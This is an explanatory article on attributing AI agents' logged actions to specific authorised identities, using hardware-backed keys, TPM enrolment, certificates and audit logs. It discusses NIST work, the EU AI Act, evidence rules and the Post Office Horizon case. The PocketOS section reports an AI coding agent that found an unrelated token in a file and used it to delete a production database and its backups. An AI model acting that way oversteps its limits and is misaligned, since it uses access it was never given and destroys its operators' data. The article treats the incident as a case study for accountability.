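# Attributing the logged actions of AI agents to authorised identities with hardware-backed keys

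## AI agents, logs and cryptographic keys: the background

An AI agent is a program in which a model, usually a large language model, chooses actions and carries them out through tools with limited human supervision. Companies now let agents edit code, query databases and reconfigure cloud systems. When something goes wrong, an investigator needs to use those systems' logs for attribution, which means determining which agent performed an action, on which machine and under whose authority. Most logs are not enough on their own because they identify the credential used for a request, and several people and programs may hold the same credential.

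Some remedies rely on cryptography. Each agent gets a hardware-backed key, which is a private key held in a component that signs with it but is designed never to release it. The agent signs what it does, and someone keeps the signatures. Chip bank cards have worked roughly this way for decades. Standards bodies and vendors are still working out how to apply the idea to agents.

### One request, from task to log entry

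Suppose an engineer tells an agent that a test database is nearly full and asks it to clear out old data. The model never touches the database. It receives text (the request, plus a list of tools it may call) and returns text, in this case a structured call to a tool named `run_sql` with a statement to run. The software around the model, which engineers often call the harness, reads that output, opens a connection to the database and presents a credential: a password, say, that someone saved in a configuration file months ago. The database checks the password, checks what the account may do, runs the statement and writes a line like this one:

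```
2026-11-12T14:03:22Z account=deploy-svc from=10.2.8.14
DELETE FROM test_orders WHERE created < '2026-06-01'  rows=48210
```

The harness then returns the result to the model, which may call another tool. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop as a notable feature of agents, which may fetch tools and data for the model many times within one task. One sentence from the engineer can therefore produce dozens of log lines across several services.

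The line above contains an account name, a network address, a statement and a row count. It does not identify the engineer, the agent or the model. If the team's deployment script also logs in as `deploy-svc`, the line does not show whether the agent or the script deleted the rows. The chat transcript or the harness's own log may contain the missing facts, but whoever runs the harness can usually edit those records, and often only a similar timestamp connects them to the database's line.

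Three terms describe what passed between the harness and the database. Identification is the claim that the connection belongs to `deploy-svc`. Authentication is the check on that claim, here by matching the password. Authorisation is the decision that `deploy-svc` may delete rows from `test_orders`. A connection can be authenticated without being authorised. If the agent had tried to delete rows from the production table, a well-configured database would have accepted the password but refused the deletion. For attribution, an authorised identity is a person, agent or service that the system knows and that had permission for the action at the time, so identification, authentication and authorisation must all succeed.

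### Copyable secrets and signatures

An API key is a simple example of a bearer credential, a secret that works for whoever holds it. The service issues a long random string, the agent sends it with every request, and the service checks it against its records. In *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo write that static API keys "do not prove identity", because any person or service with access to the key can call the API. They add that people often leave these keys unprotected in configuration files, markdown files and logs.

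An API key's identifier in a log shows only that somebody had the secret. That could be the agent, the engineer who set it up, a second agent reading the same file, a thief, or an employee of the service that received the key. The key also isn't tied to the content of the request, so someone could change `test_orders` to `orders` in the stored line without invalidating the key identifier beside it.

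Digital signatures tie the evidence to the content without sending the secret anywhere. They build on cryptographic hash functions, which turn a message of any length into a short, fixed-length value called a digest. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit digest. The same input always gives the same digest, changing one character gives an unrelated digest, and finding two inputs with the same digest should be infeasible. But a plain hash involves no secret, so anyone who edits a log line can compute a new digest to match, and the hash alone is not evidence of who wrote the line.

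The secret comes from a key pair: a private key $sk$, which the owner keeps, and a public key $pk$, which anyone may have. Recovering $sk$ from $pk$ should be infeasible. To sign a message $m$, the owner computes its digest $H(m)$ and combines it with the private key; anybody can then check the result with the public one:

$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}(sk, H(m)), \qquad \mathrm{Verify}(pk, H(m), \sigma) \in \{\text{accept}, \text{reject}\}$$

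Cryptographers require that an attacker who can obtain signatures on any messages they like still has only a negligible chance of producing a valid signature on a message the owner never signed. If a scheme meets this requirement and a signature passes the check, something with access to $sk$ signed exactly this message. An auditor can repeat the check years later with the message, the signature and the public key, without having to trust whoever stored the log. The service could not have forged the entry, because it never held the private key. It could have done so with an API key, because the agent would have sent it the whole secret.

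This claim covers only the use of a key. The signature doesn't reliably show when it was made, and someone who records a signed request can send it again unless the message includes a fresh number or timestamp that the service checks. The public key $pk$ is just a number, so an investigator who wants a name needs a certificate. This is a statement that a given public key belongs to a given name for a given period, signed by an authority that the verifier already trusts. Certificates are public, so an agent that presents one must also sign something fresh with the matching private key to prove that it can use that key. A certificate is also only as reliable as the check that the authority made before issuing it. If the authority certified `cleanup-agent-7` for whoever asked, a valid signature leads the investigator to a name that anyone could have claimed.

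OAuth 2.0, the usual standard for granting software limited access to a service, uses tokens that are often bearer credentials. An extension called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP) binds the token to a key pair and requires the client to sign a small proof with each request, so a thief who has only the token cannot use it. NIST recommends DPoP against many kinds of token theft. DPoP only partly supports attribution, because the proof covers the web address and type of request but not the body, where the SQL statement would be.

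All of this assumes that the private key stays private. A key in an ordinary file is as easy to copy as an API key, and after a theft no verifier can tell the thief's signatures from the owner's. A hardware-backed key is held inside a separate component, such as a Trusted Platform Module (TPM, a security chip on a server's motherboard), a USB security key or a protected part of a phone's processor. The component offers no command that exports the private key in usable form, so copying the machine's disk does not copy the key. Software sends the component a digest and gets back a signature. A malicious program on the same machine can often do this too, but the signature could only have been requested by something that had access to the component at that moment, rather than by anyone who had ever seen a secret. To rely on this, the verifier needs evidence that the key really is in hardware,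 because the signature looks the same either way.

### Where the question comes from

In February 2026, Booth and colleagues asked industry whether agent identities should be tied to "specific hardware, software, or organizational boundaries", and how this could be enforced. Their draft concept paper centres on a list of questions and comes from the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that builds example security systems out of commercial products. They also asked whether the data describing an agent's identity should be fixed or last only as long as a task, and how agents can log their actions and intent in a verifiable, tamper-proof way. Finally, they asked how an organisation can bind agent actions to a human authorisation and get non-repudiation, meaning evidence strong enough that a party cannot credibly deny the actions.

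The paper leaves these questions open, but it names six standards that the project is considering. They cover connections between models and tools, access tokens, login, credentials for running software, account management and access policy. None is a standard for hardware keys or tamper-evident logs, so the paper provides the least material on the two questions that matter most for attribution. The project's scope is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. It would cover agents that an enterprise runs itself, for office work, security operations or software development, and leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later.

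The comment period ran from 5 February to 2 April and brought in more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a November conference talk. Some vendors published their responses. Spruce Systems (2026) recommended tying agent identities to specific hardware, software and organisational boundaries, so that others can attribute the agent's actions. It would assign the identity and its permissions to the environment in which an agent runs, much as operators already provision storage or network access. *NIST and AI agents*, by DePriest, Wang and Malnick (2026) of the password-manager company 1Password, divides the problem into parts that include identification, attestation (signed evidence about a machine's keys or software), enrolment and authentication. Both firms are developing or selling identity technology, so they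 have a commercial interest in recommending it for agents.

The NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's web page, links to a summary of the comments on a new resource hub. (The "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which the page now uses where the concept paper has "AI".) The August post is another guide to what respondents raised, since Fisher and Galluzzo drew its topics from the comments and from wider talks with people in the field. It covers five bad habits:

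- people share their own credentials with agents;
- developers equip agents with long-lived keys and tokens;
- organisations grant agents access that is far too broad;
- agents run under a person's local account, where they can impersonate that person;
- agents ask for human approval so often that people click "allow" without reading.

The last of these matters more for attribution than it might seem, because a reflexive click leaves the same record as a considered one.

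NIST now has a fairly firm position on one half of the concept paper's question, which is that agents should have their own unique identifiers, credentials and entitlements, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates them. The post's only remark on hardware is that many people believe cloud deployments will offer better security services, partly because these can draw on hardware roots of trust (components from which the rest of a system's security checks start). Fisher and Galluzzo still expect people to keep running agents on their own computers.

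They also maintain that these problems are decades old and that existing identity standards are the right foundation. However, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), which covers a separate NIST request on the security of agents in general, reports wide agreement among respondents that agents present novel threats, and that established security principles still matter but need adapting. A reader at the firm Hushmesh objected more sharply in the comments under the August post, arguing that an agent inherits the trust boundary of whoever creates and operates it, including their infrastructure, staff and key management, and that any outsider who relies on the agent's identity inherits all of that too. Hushmesh has a rival architecture to promote, but the objection doesn't depend on that architecture. If an operator can issue agent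 keys at will, a signature made with one of those keys will not settle a dispute between that operator and anyone else.

The NCCoE lists the project's status as "Soliciting Comments" and now reviews feedback on a rolling basis. Galluzzo's talk description calls the demonstration project "planned". The project would eventually produce a practice guide, with example systems built in the NCCoE's laboratories. Related work has moved faster. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. On 27 October, Booth (2026) and three co-authors published the second post in the series, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. Someone building an attribution system today can use principles and component standards from NIST, but has no finished NCCoE design to copy.

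In *Overcoming the biggest blocker to AI production*, a TechRadar opinion piece of 1 September 2026, Ev Kontsevoy argues that every person, machine, piece of running software and AI agent in a company's infrastructure should have an identity secured by a hardware root of trust. Kontsevoy is chief executive of Teleport, which sells infrastructure identity products, so he has a commercial interest in this design. He says identity systems developed around humans and machines, and that agents are a third kind of actor, error-prone like people but working at machine speed around the clock. He thinks a separate identity system for agents would be the worst response, because identities in one system are anonymous to all the others. He would give agents the same type of identity as the machines they run on and the people who authorise them, abolish API keys and passwords, and tie short-lived privileges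 to specific actions that a human has authorised.

His main example supports only part of this. He writes that an agent deleted a company's entire production database and its backups in nine seconds. Narrower privileges might have prevented that, but a hardware-backed identity would only have made it clearer afterwards which agent did it. He also claims that attackers cannot impersonate a trusted machine once its identity is rooted in hardware. That is plausible if the attacker has only a copied credential, but too strong if the attacker is already running code on the machine.

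A harder problem is defining a hardware identity for an agent, which has no hardware of its own. A person can carry a security key and a server can have a chip soldered to its board, but an agent may exist for only four minutes, alongside fifty others on the same server. Its identity can be tied to hardware only indirectly. For instance, the machine's key can sign a certificate for a short-lived key that the agent uses. Somebody then has to establish which program on that machine was using the short-lived key.

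## Deciding what a log must prove

Suppose that a company's cloud audit log contains this line, and that nobody at the company remembers having anything to do with it:

```
02:14  role=deploy-bot  action=DeleteDatabase  target=orders  result=success
```

A role is a named set of permissions that several users can take on. At this company, twelve agents and three engineers can act as `deploy-bot`. One of the engineers, B, had given one of the agents, A, some maintenance work that evening, so the obvious explanation is that agent A deleted the database with B's permission.

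The line is consistent with that story, but also with a lot of others. To support the claim "agent A did this with B's permission", five things must hold:

1. The entry is genuine. The cloud service wrote it when the deletion happened, and nobody has invented or altered it since.
2. The credential's rightful holder used it, as opposed to a thief or someone who came across a copy.
3. That holder was agent A.
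4. A was running the software its owners expected, meaning the harness, model, instructions and tools that they had approved.
5. B's permission was in force. B had the right to give it, it covered deleting this database, and it had not lapsed by 02:14.

The condition about software applies to agents, though nobody asks the same of an engineer, because an agent's name refers to an arrangement of parts. Anyone who can rewrite the agent's instructions or swap its model can make something quite different act under the same name. If an intruder did that to A at midnight, it would be wrong to blame A's owners for choosing a reckless agent, even though the deletion was made with A's own credential.

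Because the claim needs all five conditions, small doubts add up. An investigator who is 95% sure of each one, given that the earlier ones hold, should be only about 77% sure of the claim:

$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77$$

To be 95% sure overall, she would need to be about 99% sure of each of the five. These numbers are illustrative, and in practice one is usually far weaker than the rest.

More modest claims need less proof. A team that just wants to restore the database needs to know only that the entry is genuine. A team deciding whether to lock out an intruder also needs to know whether a rightful holder used the credential. Disciplining B, or telling a customer whose agent was at fault, requires all five. So it makes sense to decide who will rely on a log, and who might dispute it, before deciding what to record.

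### Shared roles and borrowed logins

The `deploy-bot` role is a shared credential. Another common arrangement is for an engineer to lend an agent a personal login, in which case the line would say `user=b`. The two go wrong in different places:

| What must hold | Shared role | Person's login lent to an agent |
|---|---|---|
| The entry is genuine | Unaffected, unless the role can also edit the log | Unaffected, unless the person can also edit the log |
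| The rightful holder used the credential | Hard to show with fifteen holders | False, because the agent used it |
| The holder was A | Not shown | Not shown, and the log names B |
| A ran the expected software | No evidence | No evidence |
| B's permission was in force | Shows only what the role may do | B's access rights look like B's consent |

With the shared role, every one of the fifteen users would have produced exactly the same entry. If $E$ is the entry and $X$ and $Y$ are any two of them, then

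$$\frac{P(E \mid X)}{P(E \mid Y)} = 1$$

and the entry gives no reason to suspect one more than the other. Whatever the investigator thought about A and B before she opened the log, she should still think afterwards. If she had nothing else to go on, the chance that it was A would be at most one in fifteen, or about 7%. Records from other systems may well separate the fifteen, but the role's name cannot.

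The log also records the wrong permission. The service checked that the company allows `deploy-bot` to delete databases, a permission that applies at all times and for all fifteen users. The check would have passed even if B had told A to leave the `orders` database alone.

A borrowed login is arguably worse for B than a shared role, because the log names B when A was the one who acted. With a shared role, it is at least clear that the log doesn't identify who acted. The borrowed login also makes the deletion look authorised, since B's own access rights allowed it. B may have lent the login only so that A could tidy up some test data, but the entry doesn't record that limit.

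Lending a login also makes it harder to hold B to account. If B deleted the database by hand, B can claim that the agent did it, and nobody can use the log to disprove the claim.

NIST's August post calls credential sharing a bad idea "in all contexts", whether people or agents do it. According to the post, accountability depends on verifying both the identity and the permissions of whoever attempts a transaction, and sharing breaks the link between the two. NIST expects the worst problems in sectors that treat non-repudiation as a core security feature, such as financial transactions and health information exchange. The post also notes that an agent using a person's account may act without that person's full understanding or consent. Consumer businesses face a harder problem because they have little control over a customer's agent and may be unable to tell it from the customer.

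Part of the remedy needs no special hardware. A commenter from Atsign, which makes identity software for agents, described giving each agent its own name under the person it works for, so that the log records that Alice's agent acted on her authority, not that Alice acted herself. This corrects the misleading name when everyone behaves honestly, but it doesn't address stolen credentials or altered software.

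### Horizon: changes under a sub-postmaster's name

The best-documented case of records that pointed to the wrong person involved Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu operated and the British Post Office used in its branches from 2000. When a branch's accounts showed a shortfall, the Post Office held the sub-postmaster who ran the branch responsible, and it prosecuted hundreds of sub-postmasters. A group of them sued in Bates v Post Office.

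In his ruling on the computer system, *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, Fraser (2019) found that Fujitsu could insert, edit and delete branch transaction data without the sub-postmaster's knowledge or consent. Before the trial, the parties strongly disputed whether a sub-postmaster could have spotted an inserted transaction. Fujitsu's witnesses had accepted a former support engineer's account by the time they testified, and one of them, Mr Godeseth, confirmed that an inserted transaction would look as though the sub-postmaster had made it.

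In late 2007, for example, Fujitsu staff found a faulty foreign-currency entry for $1,000 in a branch's records and inserted an opposite entry to cancel it. They attached an explanatory comment that the branch could not see, and the incident record contained advice not to tell the branch. Afterwards the branch showed a loss of $1,000, and a Fujitsu employee wrote that this appeared to be a genuine loss at the branch. Fraser called that statement "simply insupportable" and found that the correction had made matters worse.

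Better logs of what Fujitsu's staff did could have settled such questions. Fujitsu kept no logs of privileged users before 2009. From then until July 2015, the logs recorded only when someone logged on and off, and the experts on both sides agreed that even the later logs were not a useful source of evidence about remote access. Everyone on the relevant support team held a role called APPSUP, which let them do more or less anything to the system, although Fujitsu's design reserved it for temporary use in emergencies. The claimants' expert counted 2,175 uses of the role between 2009 and 2019, roughly one per working day, but nobody could say with confidence what had happened during them.

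Godeseth wrote that, as far as he was aware, privileged users had never changed transaction data in the online version of Horizon. Fraser held that this did not help the Post Office, because Godeseth had no means of knowing. Likewise, the absence of an entry in a log is evidence against an event only if the log would have recorded that event.

The judgment finds that remote changes had affected branch accounts in some instances, but it does not show how many of the claimants' shortfalls came from them. Software bugs were a large part of the case, and the records were too poor for a count. The judgment also distinguishes Fujitsu from the Post Office, whose own staff could insert transactions only while in a branch.

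The most useful lesson for logging agents' actions may be that the sub-postmasters blamed on the basis of the records were the people least able to check them. They could see their own transaction logs for only 42 days, later 60. Only the audit data showed which buttons someone had pressed in the branch, and the Post Office had to request that data from Fujitsu. An engineer could be in much the same position if an agent uses their login and another team runs the agent and keeps its logs.

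### PocketOS: a token made for something else

On 24 April 2026 an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. This is evidently the nine-second deletion that Kontsevoy used as an example in TechRadar. The company's founder, Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database and its volume-level backups with a single call to Railway, the company's infrastructure provider. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported that the outage lasted 30 hours.

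The Railway token belonged to PocketOS, which had created it to manage web domains. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the live system, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It then found the token in a file unrelated to the task. gu-log's *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (2026), a blog commentary, quotes the founder as saying that the company would never have stored the token if it had known that the token could also delete production volumes.

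The commentary also reproduces the agent's request, which contains the bearer token, an instruction to delete a volume and the volume's identifier, but no field for an agent, a model or a person. From this request, Railway could have logged the token, the account it belonged to, the time, the network address the request came from and the volume it deleted. As with any bearer credential, nothing in the request showed who had sent it. The agent used curl, a standard command-line program, and an engineer typing the same command would have sent the same text.

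Railway accepted the token and allowed the deletion, so the action was authorised under its access controls. But PocketOS had made the token for domains, and by the founder's account nobody had asked for the deletion. A log that recorded "authorised: yes" would have been accurate about the token's permissions, but would have misled readers into thinking that someone had approved the deletion.

The public evidence that the agent did it therefore comes from the customer's side. Part of it is what the founder calls a written confession, in which the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a model asked to explain a deletion will write an explanation based on the text it is given, and might well do so even if another program had sent the request. Cursor's record of the command would be better evidence, if nobody could have edited it.

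The founder's account is plausible, but a less honest company could blame an agent for an employee's mistake, and a provider with only this request in its log would struggle to prove otherwise.

### What the EU AI Act asks of a log

The main European rules on AI logs are in three articles of the EU AI Act, and they apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and must support monitoring by the provider, which supplies the system, and by the deployer, which uses it. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers.

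The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties without changing the wording of the three articles. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. High-risk systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Older guides, such as Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*, still give August 2026 as the deadline for Annex III.

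That guide tells developers their agent is "probably high-risk", which seems too sweeping, because the classification depends on what the agent is for. An agent that filters job applications is very likely high-risk, but one that maintains a retailer's database, like agent A, probably isn't.

Some vendors interpret Article 12 as requiring much more than record-keeping. Kolhe (2026), in *The Attribution Gap*, lists it under the question of who authorised an agent's access. Kolhe stresses the word "technically", arguing that a workflow log shows what happened, whereas an audit trail shows who acted, with what authority and when that authority expired. Kolhe is a senior director at Okta, which sells identity products for agents. *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a post on a European Commission community site by the maker of a signing tool called Vaara, goes further.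 The post, which gives the maker's view and not the Commission's, argues that the Act really requires records that a third party can verify without trusting the operator, and it proposes a signed receipt for every action.

As worded, Article 12 does not require each agent to have a cryptographic identity. Neither vendor explicitly says that it does, but a reader could easily get that impression from them. "Technically" means that the capability for logging must be built into the system. The article does not mention keys or signatures, and it does not require a record of who authorised an action.

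Its third paragraph makes the vendors' reading harder still. For remote biometric identification systems, which match people's faces or other features against a database from a distance, it prescribes a minimum set of fields. These include the times of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. So the legislators did demand identities in one narrow category, and there they asked for those of the human checkers. (The Help Net Security guide overlooks this paragraph when it says that the regulation requires no specific fields.)

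Article 12 concerns the logs that the AI system itself generates. For an agent, these are mostly the harness's records, which the operator can usually edit. The article does not require a database that the agent accesses to keep its own record.

The vendors have a better argument based on the purpose of Article 12, which calls for a level of traceability appropriate to what the system is for. A regulator might reasonably decide that a system of twenty agents awarding welfare benefits is not traceable if nobody can tell which agent made a decision. The Commission is responsible for issuing guidelines on how to apply Articles 12 and 26, and the amending regulation requires it to request supporting standards without undue delay. Signed records are currently one possible way to comply, but they could become the expected way for some systems.

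Help Net Security's guide is more careful on this point, although its author is also developing a log-signing tool. It concedes that Article 12 does not say "tamper-proof", but argues that logs someone could silently alter have "zero" evidentiary value. This claim about usefulness is too strong, because people routinely rely on ordinary logs when nobody had a motive to change them or when separate systems recorded the same events.

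The retention period is a more practical weakness. The Vaara post describes a hypothetical dispute that begins eighteen months after the event. A company that kept its logs for exactly six months could have complied with the Act but would no longer have the logs when the dispute began.

Kolhe also cites Moffatt v Air Canada, a 2024 decision in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice on fares. In his view, the airline's inability to show who had configured and authorised the chatbot exposed an accountability gap. But the passenger did not need that information to win. Someone harmed by a company's agent may need to show only that the agent belonged to the company. Finer attribution matters more when the company wants to know which of its people or agents was responsible, or when two companies blame each other.

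### Admissible, and still weak

A court must decide whether to consider a log before it decides what the log shows. In US federal courts, Federal Rule of Evidence 901 sets a fairly low bar for the first decision. The party offering the log must produce enough evidence to support a finding that the log is what the party says it is. For computer records, one accepted way to do this is to describe the system that made the record and show that it produces accurate results.

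Since December 2017, two further provisions have often made it unnecessary to call a witness for this. Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic process or system, and lets a qualified person certify in writing that the system produces an accurate result. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file, and the certificate describes a process of digital identification, usually comparing the copy's hash with the original's. Under both rules, the other side must get notice and a fair chance to challenge the certificate.

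The `deploy-bot` entry would probably pass. The cloud provider or a qualified engineer could certify that the audit service reliably records deletions, and a matching hash could show that the copy in court is identical to the stored file, but neither would identify agent A. If the company described the exhibit as "our audit log for that night", it would have authenticated only the log, and the other side could still point out that fifteen users shared the role.

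The committee that drafted these provisions gave a similar example in its notes, where a certificate establishes that a printout of a web page is authentic but the defendant can still object that someone else put the defamatory statement on the page. A matching hash shows only that two files are the same. If someone doctored the log on Monday and an examiner copied it on Tuesday, the hashes of the log and the copy will still match. Detecting Monday's change requires records designed to reveal alterations made after they were written.

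A log's weight is how much it should count as evidence, and it depends on the point in dispute. An entry might be strong evidence that the database disappeared at 02:14 but almost worthless as evidence that A was responsible. It carries more weight on A's responsibility if, say, A's own transcript and the network records agree with it, and if different people control those records.

Courts can also give a log too much weight. For most of the Horizon years, English courts presumed that a computer had been working properly unless someone produced evidence to the contrary. That put the burden on sub-postmasters, who had few means of finding such evidence.

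NIST's catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53, sets a much higher standard than the rules on admissibility. Its non-repudiation control, AU-10, calls for irrefutable evidence that an individual, or a process acting on an individual's behalf, performed an action. An agent working for an engineer fits the description of such a process quite well. The organisation chooses which actions the control covers, and NIST includes AU-10 only in its baseline for high-impact systems, so even a US federal agency does not have to apply it everywhere.

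The control leaves the choice of technology open, though its discussion mentions digital signatures and message receipts. Optional enhancements cover binding the producer's identity to the information and checking that binding. A role name that fifteen users share cannot bind an entry to one of them. For the `deploy-bot` entry to come close to such a binding, the company would need A to attach something to its request that the other fourteen users could not have produced.

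## Giving an agent a key held in hardware

To tell agent A apart from the other fourteen users of `deploy-bot`, the company can give A a private key that works only on A's machine and have A sign its requests with it. Creating the key takes one command. The harder step is enrolment, in which the company's certificate authority must verify, from network messages alone, that the key is in hardware, that the hardware is in a particular machine, and that A is the program using the key.

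### Enrolling a TPM

Suppose A runs on a server named `build-12`, which has a TPM. The chip contains a random value, the endorsement seed, that never leaves it. The TPM computes an endorsement key (EK) from this seed and a standard template, and it gets the same key every time, even after someone wipes the server's disk. Many manufacturers sign a certificate for the EK's public half. The authority starts by checking this certificate against a list of manufacturers it trusts. If it skipped the check, an impostor could run a program that imitates a TPM, answer every later message correctly and keep the private keys in an ordinary file.

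The certificate shows that the chip is genuine, but not who owns it, and an attacker's laptop probably has a genuine TPM too. So the company needs an inventory that links each EK to one of its own machines, ideally from the day the machine arrived. Without it, the attacker could enrol the laptop as `build-12`. Some computer makers help by supplying a platform certificate, which links the EK certificate to the machine's serial number. The Trusted Computing Group, which writes the TPM standards, covers these certificates under provenance in its *Overview of TCG Technologies for Device Identification and Attestation*.

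The EK can normally decrypt but not sign, which keeps a permanent identifier of the chip out of everyday traffic. The server therefore has the TPM create an attestation key (AK) for signing statements about the TPM's own contents. The AK should be generated by the TPM, unable to leave it, and "restricted", which stops anyone from using the key to sign a forged TPM statement. Genuine statements start with a four-byte marker (the byte FF followed by the letters "TCG"). According to a comment in *activation.go*, a file in Google's open-source attestation library, the marker can be present only if the TPM generated the whole structure. The TPM enforces this by refusing to use a restricted key on outside data that starts with the marker. If the authority accepted an unrestricted AK, malware on `build-12` could write a false statement that a key was in hardware and have the TPM sign it.

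The authority now has an EK that it trusts and an AK that it knows only from the server's description. As Drake (2026) points out in *Agent Identity Registry System*, a signature from the AK would not help, because the AK's attributes would still be only the applicant's claim. The EK certificate is not secret, so an impostor could copy the certificate from `build-12` and submit it with an AK made in software.

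Credential activation closes this gap. The authority computes the AK's name $N$, which is a hash of its public key and attributes. It then picks a random seed $r$ and a random secret $s$, and sends two encrypted values:

$$c_1 = \mathrm{Enc}(pk_{EK},\, r), \qquad c_2 = \mathrm{Enc}'(\mathrm{KDF}(r, N),\, s)$$

Here $\mathrm{KDF}$ is a function that turns its inputs into an encryption key. The TPM recovers $r$ with the EK's private half and computes $N$ from the AK it holds. It then derives the same encryption key and recovers $s$, which the server sends back. If the AK were in another chip or had different attributes, the TPM would derive the wrong key and return an error. Google's *Credential Activation* describes this as a way to trust a new key, since the authority learns that the AK has acceptable properties and is in the same TPM as the EK. Google's library uses a 32-byte secret, so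 an impostor has no realistic chance of guessing it.

A still needs a key for its own requests. Most software gives the TPM a finished digest to sign, which a restricted key cannot sign, so the TPM creates another, unrestricted key. The AK then signs a statement that contains the new key's name. The authority checks the signature, recomputes the name from the public key it received, and confirms that the TPM generated the key and cannot export it. If the authority skipped these checks, a program on `build-12` could submit a key stored in a file. The certificate would describe that key as hardware-backed, and anyone with a copy of the file could sign as A from anywhere.

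Finally, the authority issues a short-lived certificate that links the new key to A's name. The certificate records the company's decision that A may use this key, but adds no evidence about the chip. Somebody must have made and written down that decision beforehand, or any program on the server could claim A's name. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) argue in *Who Governs the Machine?* that attestation has no governance value for an unregistered agent with no owner, and it seems to have no value for attribution in that case either.

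Two AK certificates don't necessarily belong to two machines, because one TPM can hold several AKs with certificates from different authorities, as Intel notes in its documentation. The chip can't distinguish A from other programs, so an intruder with full control of `build-12` can usually still get signatures from it.

### Other places to keep the key

Many coding agents run on developers' Macs, which have no TPM. Apple's chips contain a separate processor, the Secure Enclave, that can generate a signing key and use it without revealing it to the rest of the computer. An outsider may find it hard to confirm that a key is in the Secure Enclave. Where Apple's App Attest service is available, the May version of Drake's draft uses it to provide evidence signed by Apple. Otherwise the verifier accepts the first key it receives and requires the same one from then on, which is known as trust on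 first use.

This shows that the same key is still in use, but not that it is held in hardware, because a key in an ordinary file could produce the same exchange. Drake's October version therefore forbids treating the "enclave" label alone as proof that a key resists extraction. His enrolment service still relies on trust on first use for Apple devices. This method is more convincing when the company enrols a new Mac itself before giving it to the developer.

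A hardware security module (HSM) is a dedicated device that stores keys and signs for many applications, often over a network. Cloud providers rent out a similar service. This is convenient because A can use the same key from any machine, but it also means the key is no longer tied to one machine. A must authenticate to the key service, and if it does so with an API key, a thief who copies the API key can request signatures from anywhere without extracting the signing key. The company then has a hardware-backed signature whose link to A is only as strong as a bearer credential.

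An HSM can at least provide good evidence about the key itself. *PKIX Key Attestation* (2025), an Internet-Draft, defines a format for reporting how a key is protected and the state of the hardware platform. A verifier can request a report on one key or on all the application keys in one part of the HSM.

With a trusted execution environment, the company can control which program gets the key. When the environment starts, the code inside it generates a temporary key pair, and the processor signs a report containing the temporary public key and a measurement of the code. A key service checks the report and, if the measurement matches an approved program, encrypts A's signing key with the temporary public key. Even the server's administrator should then be unable to use A's key with a different program, which a TPM in its usual setup would allow.

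This arrangement has two drawbacks. Every software update changes the measurement, so someone has to keep the approved list current. The service also hands out copies of the key. If fifty instances of A receive the same one, their signatures don't show which instance acted, and the company again has a shared credential, though only approved programs share it. Attribution works better if each instance generates its own key inside the environment and the authority certifies that key after checking the report. Kurtz and Krawiecka recommend trusted execution environments only for the riskiest agents, such as those that handle sensitive data or act across organisational boundaries. Their framework is a proposal, and they call for deployment studies to test it.

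### What should receive the identity?

So far A has been one program on one server. In practice a company might run fifty copies of A across ten servers, with each copy handling several tasks and starting its own helpers. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) separates four things that people call an agent's identity: the trained model, the configured agent (its instructions and tools), the running workload, and the authority that a person or organisation has delegated to it. It argues that confusing these leads to solutions that don't fit the problem. A hash of the model's weights, for instance, would be the same for every company that runs that model.

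Authority needs a record of its own. For the signing key, the company has roughly these options:

| The key belongs to | A signature separates | It does not separate | Typical life of the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine | `build-12` from other servers | Programs on `build-12` | Years |
| The agent program | A from the company's other agents | Copies of A | Months |
| The running instance | One copy of A from another | Tasks that this copy handles | Minutes to days |
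| The session | One task from the next | Helpers working on the task | Minutes to hours |
| The sub-agent | A helper from the agent that started it | The helper's individual steps | Seconds to minutes |

Giving everything its own key, as in the last row, helps only if something stops one holder from using another's key. Many harnesses run an agent and its sub-agents inside a single operating-system process, where they share memory. A compromised agent there could read a sub-agent's key and sign as that sub-agent, so the extra name would be little more than a label assigned by the harness.

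By default, each running instance should probably have its own key and include the session and sub-agent in the records it signs. A sub-agent should get its own key if it runs in its own process or container. The company also needs a stable name for the agent program, or it will have thousands of short-lived identities and no easy way to see that they all belonged to copies of A.

Most organisations are far from doing this. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% treat agents as independent identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. Even giving each agent program its own key would be a large improvement for organisations that use shared keys.

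### One chip, hundreds of agents

Suppose 200 agents run on `build-12`, each lasting four minutes and taking 60 actions. If the TPM signed every action, it would need to produce 50 signatures a second, and many TPMs manage only a handful. The usual solution is to use the hardware key rarely, to vouch for short-lived keys held in software. In the most direct design, the server's TPM-held key $sk_T$ signs a small certificate for each instance's public key $pk_i$:

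$$C_i = \mathrm{Sign}(sk_T,\; H(pk_i,\ \text{agent name},\ \text{start},\ \text{expiry}))$$

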